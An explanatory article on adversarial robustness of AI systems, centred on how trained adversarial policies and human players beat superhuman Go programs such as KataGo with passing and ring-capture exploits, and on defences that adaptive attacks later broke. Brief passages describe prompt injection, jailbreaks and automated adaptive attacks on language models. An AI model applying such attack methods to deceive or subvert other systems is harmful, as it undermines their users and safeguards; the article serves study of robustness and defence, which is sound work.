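# When small flaws in strong AI systems become decisive under stronger adversaries

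## What does it mean for a small flaw to become decisive?

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly while someone tries to make it fail. Researchers studied the problem in spam filters in the early 2000s and in image classifiers from about 2013, and now study it in chatbots and in software agents that act on a user's behalf. They have repeatedly found systems that do very well on ordinary tests but very badly against an opponent who looks for their weak points. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that won most of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, with a trick that an amateur player then learned and repeated.

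A flaw in the system under attack, called the victim, may look tiny in testing because the situations that expose it hardly ever arise by chance. The flaw becomes decisive when an attacker can create those situations at will, using resources the attacker is willing to spend.

### Average case and worst case

Average performance is how well a system does on inputs drawn at random from some source, such as a month of ordinary email. Worst-case performance is how well it does when an opponent picks the input. Random testing measures average performance well but hardly measures the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs it a million times has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails.

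Many published robustness figures fall between the two. A tester takes a sample of ordinary inputs, searches for the most damaging permitted change to each, and reports the share of inputs on which the system broke. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this figure is still an average over the sample and guarantees nothing about any single input. The figure also depends on the search, because a poor search misses damaging changes and makes the system look safer than it is. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also distinguishes severity (how badly a failure reflects on the system) from coverage (how widely such failures occur). An audit may find a few severe failures or many mild ones.

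A failure that someone has triggered once is also far from a reliable exploit, which is an attack that, once found, works most of the times it is used. If a spam filter lets through one garbled message, the spammer gains nothing unless the message carries an advertisement, and gains little if the trick works only for that message. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask what the attacker is free to choose. An attacker who must preserve more of the input can use fewer of the system's errors. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that particular match past a copyright detector, but can crop or re-film the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Other attackers can build their input from scratch.

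Some flaws generalise across many inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes "universal" attacks on image classifiers, in which one small pattern makes the classifier err on most images it is added to. Once an attacker has found the pattern, they can use it on new images with almost no extra effort.

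### What makes an attacker stronger

Security researchers describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities, and call this description a threat model. The attack budget is the amount of resources the attacker may use, whether attempts, queries, computation, money or expert hours. Attackers with equal budgets can still differ considerably in strength.

The most obvious difference between weaker and stronger adversaries is how many attempts they can make. An attacker with thousands of accounts can try far more often than one whose only account closes after three refusals.

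How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on the feedback. The system may return only a verdict, or it may return a score showing how close the decision was, which lets the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless try. Verdicts alone can still be enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool image classifiers, even when the attacker sees little of the system.

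Access is how much the attacker knows about the inside of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data, and can compute which change to an input would do the most damage. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

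Knowing how a defence works is separate from having access to the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers take from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A secret design is not easy to replace, so the defender cannot quickly recover from a leak.

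Attackers with more computing power can run longer searches. One widely used automated attack on language models tunes a short string of text over 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes an attacker with ample computing power and argues that a defence should not count as secure if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. That is a sensible standard for judging a defence, but it is less useful for predicting who will attack a given product, since many attackers have no such cluster.

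Skill is harder to measure, and its value varies from field to field. Simple algorithms outdid any human attacker against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues find that skilled people still routinely beat automated methods against language models. Crude attacks can succeed too. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites built to steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. The study identified 100 adversarial examples among them, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

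An attacker who is short of one resource can often make up for it with another. An attacker who can't see the model's internals can query it many times instead, and one who can't make many queries can develop the attack on a similar model they own. When a test compares several attackers, the system should never look safer against a stronger one, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the tester's search for an attack got stuck.

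### Static and adaptive attacks, and how testers score them

A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the defence, as when an attacker runs last year's list of known malicious prompts against a new chatbot. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence in place. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that use extra instructions to keep a model on its user's task. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded on as little as 1 per cent of targets, while an adaptive search succeeded on more than 95 per cent against both defences.

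Those defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, for example. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to give help its training or safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as part of a story. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works for most harmful requests in a domain.

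An attack transfers when it succeeds against a system or target it was not developed against. An attacker might train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on a commercial system whose internals only the company can see. Adversarial training means training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them, as when a developer trains an image classifier on doctored road signs with the correct labels. Red-teaming means authorised attempts, by people or by software, to make a system fail, as when a company hires outsiders to attack a chatbot before release.

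Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, a term with two meanings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the proportion of attempts that breach a model's safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the published figures instead give the share of goals met, where a goal is typically one harmful request that the attacker may have tried many times. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten requests and succeeds once on each, the rate is 1 per cent of attempts and 100 per cent of goals.

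This has misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, in which one method scored 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the other had drawn only one, so nobody could tell from the scores which method was better.

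The judge, often another language model, also makes errors. In a worked example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both reports attack success rates of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

### Repetition, search and reuse

An attacker can turn a rare failure into a reliable exploit by trying until it happens (repetition), steering towards it (search), or finding it once and using it again (reuse). These methods would work differently against a hypothetical filter that is supposed to block dangerous messages but lets through one in every 10,000 random ones.

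Suppose a filter makes an error about once in every 10,000 tries. A tester with 100 tries has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing an error, so the filter will most likely look perfect. A tester with 100,000 tries should see around ten errors, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. The filter and the testers' skill are the same in both cases, and only the number of tries differs.

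The next tester has fewer tries but gets feedback. This filter returns a suspicion score with each verdict, so the tester can take a blocked message and repeatedly make small changes, keeping those that lower the score. A few dozen rounds might be enough to find an error. The number of rounds depends on whether the score falls steadily as messages get closer to an error, so the one-in-10,000 figure alone does not determine it. If the errors were isolated and the score did not fall near them, this tester would have to guess.

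The last tester has read about a phrasing that the filter misses, copies it, and gets through on the first try. If the phrasing works with any content, it will keep working until somebody fixes the filter.

The nearest real counterpart is a DeepMind experiment on simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand without falling, each starting from a randomly chosen posture (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*). In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to produce a fall, while guided search needed about 33. A 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall through random testing would have required more episodes than training, which had taken fewer than 300,000. Random testing took 77 hours, while guided search took six minutes, after 70 minutes spent preparing the guide.

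The finished robot rarely fell, and a fall either happens or does not, so its runs gave almost no information to guide the search. Earlier versions from the same training run had fallen far more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those falls to predict which starting postures were dangerous. The search then drew batches of ordinary postures and ran only the one that the network rated most dangerous in each batch. Every posture came from the range of situations on which the robot had trained. The method assumes, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, that weak and strong versions fail in related ways.

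They also replayed every starting posture that had caused a fall during training. In the median case, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall this way, a good deal better than chance. For one of the five humanoids, however, the replays produced no falls, although the robot could still fall from other postures. The same thing happened with a simulated car, whose training had included a form of adversarial training. So the copier in the invented example depends on the filter's owner being slow to repair it, and an owner who checks only known tricks may approve a filter that still has the underlying flaw.

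An attacker can easily combine search with repetition. Uesato and colleagues note that an attacker who knew how likely each input was to cause a failure could cause one fastest by repeating the input most likely to do so. Search finds that input, and repetition makes up for any randomness in the system's response. Repetition can help considerably against chatbots, because the same request can produce different answers. When Chouldechova and colleagues put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random setting, their judge counted at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. Many of those requests were not really harmful, so the figure is better evidence for the effect of repetition than for the danger of the model.

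### What a low failure rate allows one to infer

Developers test AI systems against the attackers available to them, but once released, the systems face attackers who weren't part of the tests. The problem of extrapolation is working out what a low or zero failure rate in testing implies about failures against these new attackers.

A filter that failed 3 per cent of the time would still pass 100 random tests about once in twenty, so a clean run of 100 makes a failure rate much above 3 per cent unlikely. But such a run cannot distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in a million. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid. Random testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked out a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. Even a well-measured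 failure rate applies only to an attacker who draws inputs from the same source as the tester. The rate is also an average over targets, and an attacker may need only the weakest one.

The rate gives very little direct information about search and reuse. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any nonzero probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. This result alone doesn't make every small flaw decisive, because an attacker still has to find such a prompt within a budget. Vassilev and colleagues still favour testing before release because it can make an attack require more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to put in.

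Forecasts about small flaws can also be too pessimistic. Some failures depend on conditions that no attacker controls, and others let through nothing an attacker wants. Suppose two filters each err once in 10,000 random messages. The first filter's errors share a pattern that a patient attacker could learn and apply to any message, while the second's are unrelated. Both get the same score in random testing, but only the first is likely to fail badly under attack. Forecasting how an untested attacker will fare therefore requires some evidence about which kind of filter it is. Random testing provides that evidence slowly, because it takes about 100,000 messages to produce the ten or so errors needed for a first look at whether they have anything in common.

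## How did a weak player come to beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo's flaw followed a pattern that an attacker could learn, but years of public use had not revealed it. David Wu published the program in 2019, and Go enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose it as their target because it was the strongest Go program anyone could download, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversarial policy, a strategy that learns to make one particular opponent fail, rather than trying to build a better Go player.

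### Go, and how KataGo plays it

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Players score points for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

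KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network produces a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to look ahead. It follows a line of promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average for each move that led there. The search then starts again from the current position. When it ends, the program usually plays the move it has examined most.

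At each step down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest score:

V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree onwards, n is the number examined after the move, and α is a constant. (On the opponent's turns, the program does the same from the opponent's side.) Suppose N is 101 and α is 1. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 3, which shrinks to 0.3 once the program has examined nine positions after it. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the program may never try it. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

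A program's visits are the positions it examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked human, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97 per cent of games. These figures are rough because they come from a chain of matches between programs, starting from one program's 20 straight wins over leading professionals.

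KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. These games trained its policy to imitate the moves its search chose, and its value function to predict the winner.

### Training an opponent for one victim

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It had grey-box access to KataGo's network, meaning it could use the network to evaluate any position but could not see its parameters. KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from the games it lost. Anyone who downloads a program and runs their own copy is in much the same situation as the adversary.

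Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. Its network was small and began with random parameters, so at first it could not play at all.

Wang and colleagues also changed the search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would, but the adversary's search used KataGo's policy for KataGo's turns. An ordinary search gives a low value to a trap that any good player would avoid, while the adversary's search gives it a high value if KataGo's policy predicts that KataGo will fall into it. These predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's own search. The researchers also built a version that simulated that search in full, but this multiplied the compute needed for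 each simulated reply by the victim's number of visits, which was too much for most purposes.

The adversary started against early versions of KataGo from the program's published training history, because it would have learned little about winning if it lost every game. When it won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to a stronger one. In the later of two main training runs, it then played the strongest version with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits. It also learned something from games it lost, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would own each point at the end.

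Someone could beat KataGo simply by training a better Go program for longer, but Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack. So they tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for a loop in the results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary.

### The passing exploit

The first run took the equivalent of 20.4 days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The resulting adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

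The adversary beat KataGo by securing one corner, letting KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and leaving a few stones in KataGo's territory. It then passed. KataGo, far ahead by human scoring, also passed, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the win. But the games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply automatically. Under these rules, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The stray stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, and the adversary's corner was worth more than what remained.

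KataGo's network badly misjudged these games. In a sample of 250, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the result, several Go players objected that the win was a scoring trick and that KataGo had won under any rules people use. A co-author of the paper replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as input and had trained on the ones used in these games, and that it would have lost the published sample games under every scoring rule of that type that KataGo supports. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

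The network did make a real error, but the critics were right that it mattered little in practice. The attack almost always beat the network without search, but a small amount of search lets KataGo examine what happens if both sides pass. The adversary won 15.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits, and could not exploit it at 32. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search, it won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16. Few people run KataGo with as little search as the attack needed to succeed.

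Wang and colleagues stopped the exploit with a hand-written rule. It let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when both played without search. However, the rule introduced a small weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched program often couldn't. An adversary from a separate training run learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

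People disagreed about what would follow the passing exploit. Most of the machine-learning experts the researchers consulted beforehand had expected the whole attack to fail. After the first result, some readers saw only an edge case in the rules. In the online discussion, the same author said that early results from further attacks suggested "something more general". That forecast was correct, although the author already had those early results when making it.

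### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues next ran the attack against the patched KataGo. For a long time the new adversary would have worried nobody who used the program with search. After about 220 million training steps, it was consistently beating KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It was still struggling against search until nearly 500 million steps. The strongest version, at 545 million steps, achieved these results while using 600 visits itself:

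| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 36 of 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 80 per cent.

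Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. That is substantial, but the adversary was already winning most games with much less. With 4.7 per cent of KataGo's computation, it won 65 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and with 7.6 per cent it won 94 per cent. But a tester who had stopped at 220 million training steps would have reported that search made KataGo safe. An earlier version of the paper's abstract, from January 2023, gave a win rate of more than 77 per cent against KataGo using enough search to play at a superhuman level, before the researchers trained the adversary further.

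The adversary wins by capturing a loop of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link into a loop, and the adversary slowly encircles the loop from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the loop. The adversary then captures the whole loop, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

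Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, analysed one of these games move by move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before the tenth move, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. On move 20, the adversary began building a group that looked dead, which KataGo surrounded with a ring of stones. Around move 74, the adversary started to encircle that ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website from FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work, describes the trap as one that a human would easily see and avoid.

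KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of such a game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could learn to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group is a line or a branching shape. In a large ring, the totals can travel all the way round and get added again, so a group that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty. The network can count small rings correctly because a few layers cover the whole shape and such rings are common in the training games.

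Wu tested the idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues also found positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and greatly changed KataGo's evaluation, although the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that his account was broadly right. His account of how the network counts is still a hypothesis, but the edited positions are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

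### How badly the adversary plays

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played two games against the strongest cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games over a month on KGS, a public Go server, and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

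In these games the adversary still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. They also found that giving it more than 600 visits did not help against KataGo and may have hurt. If the adversary won by calculating further ahead, the extra search should have helped.

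### From 6 per cent to most games

Wang and colleagues then tried the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs that had also learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. FAR AI gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000 rollouts, a comparable measure of search.

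These win rates, though low, suggest that the other programs shared KataGo's weakness. Gleave and colleagues estimate that even the best human players would struggle to win 1 per cent of games against these programs, and the adversary won its few games by capturing rings, just as it had against KataGo. One commenter on the essay at first concluded that the attack exposed a problem with one particular program. Tony Wang replied that a 3.5 per cent win rate against the world's top-ranked human would imply a place among the world's best 250 players, yet he could beat the adversary himself. The commenter withdrew the conclusion.

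Wu also gave test positions with large rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The other programs probably had the same flaw to the same degree, but the adversary was poor at exploiting it because it had trained only against KataGo and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it was playing a different program.

Pelrine, a more flexible attacker, used the same idea to win 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers and was the strongest bot available there at the time. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He learned the method by studying records of the adversary's games, then played without help from a computer. FAR AI reports that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere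 to win.

He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

The fairest comparison between the two attackers is on Leela Zero, where the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games and Pelrine won six of nine. Nine games is a small sample, but a player with a true win rate of 6.1 per cent would win six or more out of nine less than once in 200,000 tries, so luck does not explain the difference. Pelrine's opponent used 4,096 visits, far fewer than the adversary's opponent, and this weaker search may explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably came from Pelrine's ability to adjust the plan to his opponent, and from his skill at the rest of the game, which he needed to hold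 enough of the board for the capture to decide the result.

The adversary won thirteen of 274 games, all with the same method, so the losses were not unrelated blunders. The attacker could improve this method, and the test positions showed that the error was there even when the adversary failed to exploit it.

According to the essay, most of its readers couldn't carry out the method, because building the outer encirclement while keeping up elsewhere on the board takes sound basic Go skills. Even so, many other players have managed it. Wang and colleagues list human wins over ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt as well as KataGo.

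### Why years of play had not exposed it

Large rings hardly ever occur when both players are trying to play well. Wu estimates that vulnerable ones appear in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. The opponent must also encircle the ring to exploit it, and a player who is far behind on the board has little reason to think this will succeed. Nobody has published how often KataGo lost this way in ordinary play, so its failure rate before the attack is unknown.

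Public play had exposed other weaknesses in Go programs. They misread ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves, and the outcome depends on stones far away. They also went wrong in certain complicated openings. Wu gave KataGo a separate routine for reading ladders and added many opening variations to its training. Good players run into ladders and these openings all the time. But the ring requires a player to make a long series of poor-looking moves and give up most of the board first, which someone trying to beat KataGo by playing well would probably never do.

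Gleave and colleagues suggest that the passing exploit similarly stayed hidden for years because it worked only under computer scoring, so no human player could benefit from it.

Simple probing would not have found the ring either. Wang and colleagues tested fixed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board or mirroring the opponent. The edge strategy won 45 per cent of games as White against the original KataGo without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo had 4 visits of search, and they almost always lost to the patched version even when it did not search. The trained adversary learned the exploit in about a million games, compared with the 57 million that KataGo had played in training. It needed far fewer because every game pushed it towards whatever KataGo handled badly.

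### Is a frozen opponent a fair test?

One commenter on the essay objected that human champions never face an attack like the one on KataGo, in which the challenger can play a million games against a copy that never learns from defeat and see how it would react to any position. The commenter used the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. If someone queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times until a weakness appeared, the commenter wrote, it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten him. On this view, KataGo might be no more fragile than a top professional, and we just have no way of running the same attack on a person.

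The essay answers that chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody says that the computer won the game. A player cannot memorise a reply to every position, so whatever the computer finds has to be simple enough to learn and apply to new positions. The essay also argues that Carlsen probably has no weakness that a generally poor player could exploit, as the adversary exploits KataGo. That is a guess, since nobody has been able to search for such a weakness, and the comparison between programs and people remains unsettled.

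Pelrine's wins disprove the narrower objection that the attack works only for someone with unlimited access to the victim. He never queried JBXKata005's network and played it under the same conditions as any other visitor to the server. As far as anyone knows, discovering the flaw did require unlimited access.

Attacking a frozen copy is also a realistic test for software. Anyone can run a downloadable program as often as they like, and a program that does not learn between games will keep losing to the same trap until somebody retrains it, as KataGo's developers began to do in December 2022. Keeping a program private offers only partial protection, because an attack developed on a public program can transfer to it. In early 2023, Wang's team was still trying to get access to FineArt, a Chinese program, and people have since beaten it with the attack the team developed on KataGo.

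## Which Go exploits survived more search and retraining?

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing exploit with one hand-written rule, but nobody has found a comparable rule for rings of stones, so a program has to learn to judge them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: KataGo's own training on hand-made ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a different kind of neural network.

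The researchers expected Go to be a favourable setting for defences because the programs already play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can easily learn to avoid the ring trap. They tested each defence against an adaptive attack by continuing to train an existing adversary against the defended program. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move, so the visit counts below are the victim's.

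### Training on hand-made positions

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's games against itself started from positions written by hand to resemble the adversary's trap. Go players online kept finding new versions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. After two months, Wu reported in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically.

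The training worked against the original attack. FAR AI reports that the network released in May 2023 won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. But after Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary against that network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much of this training. After 1,098 more GPU-days, their adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The paper's introduction reports a larger recovery in win rate, from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. It omits the amount of search the victim used, and none of the retrained attacks on KataGo's own networks reached 92 per cent at 4,096 visits.

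In February 2024, Wu added positions from this new attack to the training. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 per cent. The researchers then resumed training the adversary from May 2023, this time against the May 2024 network, for 293 GPU-days. This took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the network, or 9 per cent counting all of the adversary's training. The adversary won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and was still improving when they stopped.

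The December attack had built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses, forcing the adversary into a narrower attack. The May attack used a bigger, longer ring, and the December network remained fairly easy to beat with it. Playing by hand against that network, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the December attack work at 512 visits, but the bigger ring worked on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

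### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One possible explanation is that KataGo saw too few ring positions. In the second defence, it played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. When KataGo stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it. They did this nine times, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original adversary.

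Using 256 visits, each version of the program soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it trained on. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because games against them stayed in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100 per cent, even though its opponents otherwise played badly.

The final version of the victim won about 97 per cent of its training games against the eighth adversary. The ninth adversary then beat it in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Training the ninth adversary took 26 per cent as much compute as training the victim, counting all earlier rounds on both sides.

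The undefended KataGo beat the final version more often than the adversary did, winning 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, because the defence had slightly weakened the program's general play. But KataGo won by playing better Go, while the adversary relied on its trap. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who can defend against one version of the trap can almost certainly defend against the rest, but the program seems to have learned each one more or less separately.

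### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolution made KataGo miscount the liberties of a ring, so for the third defence Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

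The original adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The adversary's full training took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, and the retraining alone took almost three-quarters as much.

| Defended system | Earlier attack's win rate | Win rate of an attack retrained for this system |
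|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5.9% (no search) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% (visits not stated) | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| Program after nine rounds | About 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The earlier attack is the original adversary in three of the rows, the December 2023 attack in the May 2024 row, and the eighth adversary in the row for the nine rounds. The May 2024 row gives the cleanest comparison because both attacks faced that network at the same number of visits. In most of the other rows, the retrained attack won far more often even though the victim searched more.

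A win rate close to zero in the middle column showed that the program could handle one version of the trap, but did not predict how it would do once the attacker adapted. A developer who saw only that column might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. A low rate also did not mean that the remaining weakness was small. The transformer, which had no training against rings, did about as well against the original attack as the specially trained programs did against theirs.

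### Attacks that more search defeated

Other attacks, most clearly the gift exploit, looked just as dangerous at first but failed when the victim searched more. Tseng and colleagues started training from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring trap, hoping it would find something new. The trained adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took only 6 per cent as much compute as training the victim.

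The exploit uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture, so a group that had looked dead survives. KataGo's developer wrote in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order that makes the shapes harmless. His best guess was that the network had learned to treat the shape as safe everywhere.

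The danger is only two or three moves ahead, so KataGo can find it by searching. The attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the exploit by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo must examine that part of the board closely enough to offer the gift, but not closely enough to see what follows. With the ring trap, an attacker benefits when KataGo examines the area less, and KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

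After Wu added gift positions to the training, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Like the low rates in the table above, this result is against a static attack. The researchers did not report retraining the gift adversary against that network, so their results don't show whether the vulnerability is fixed.

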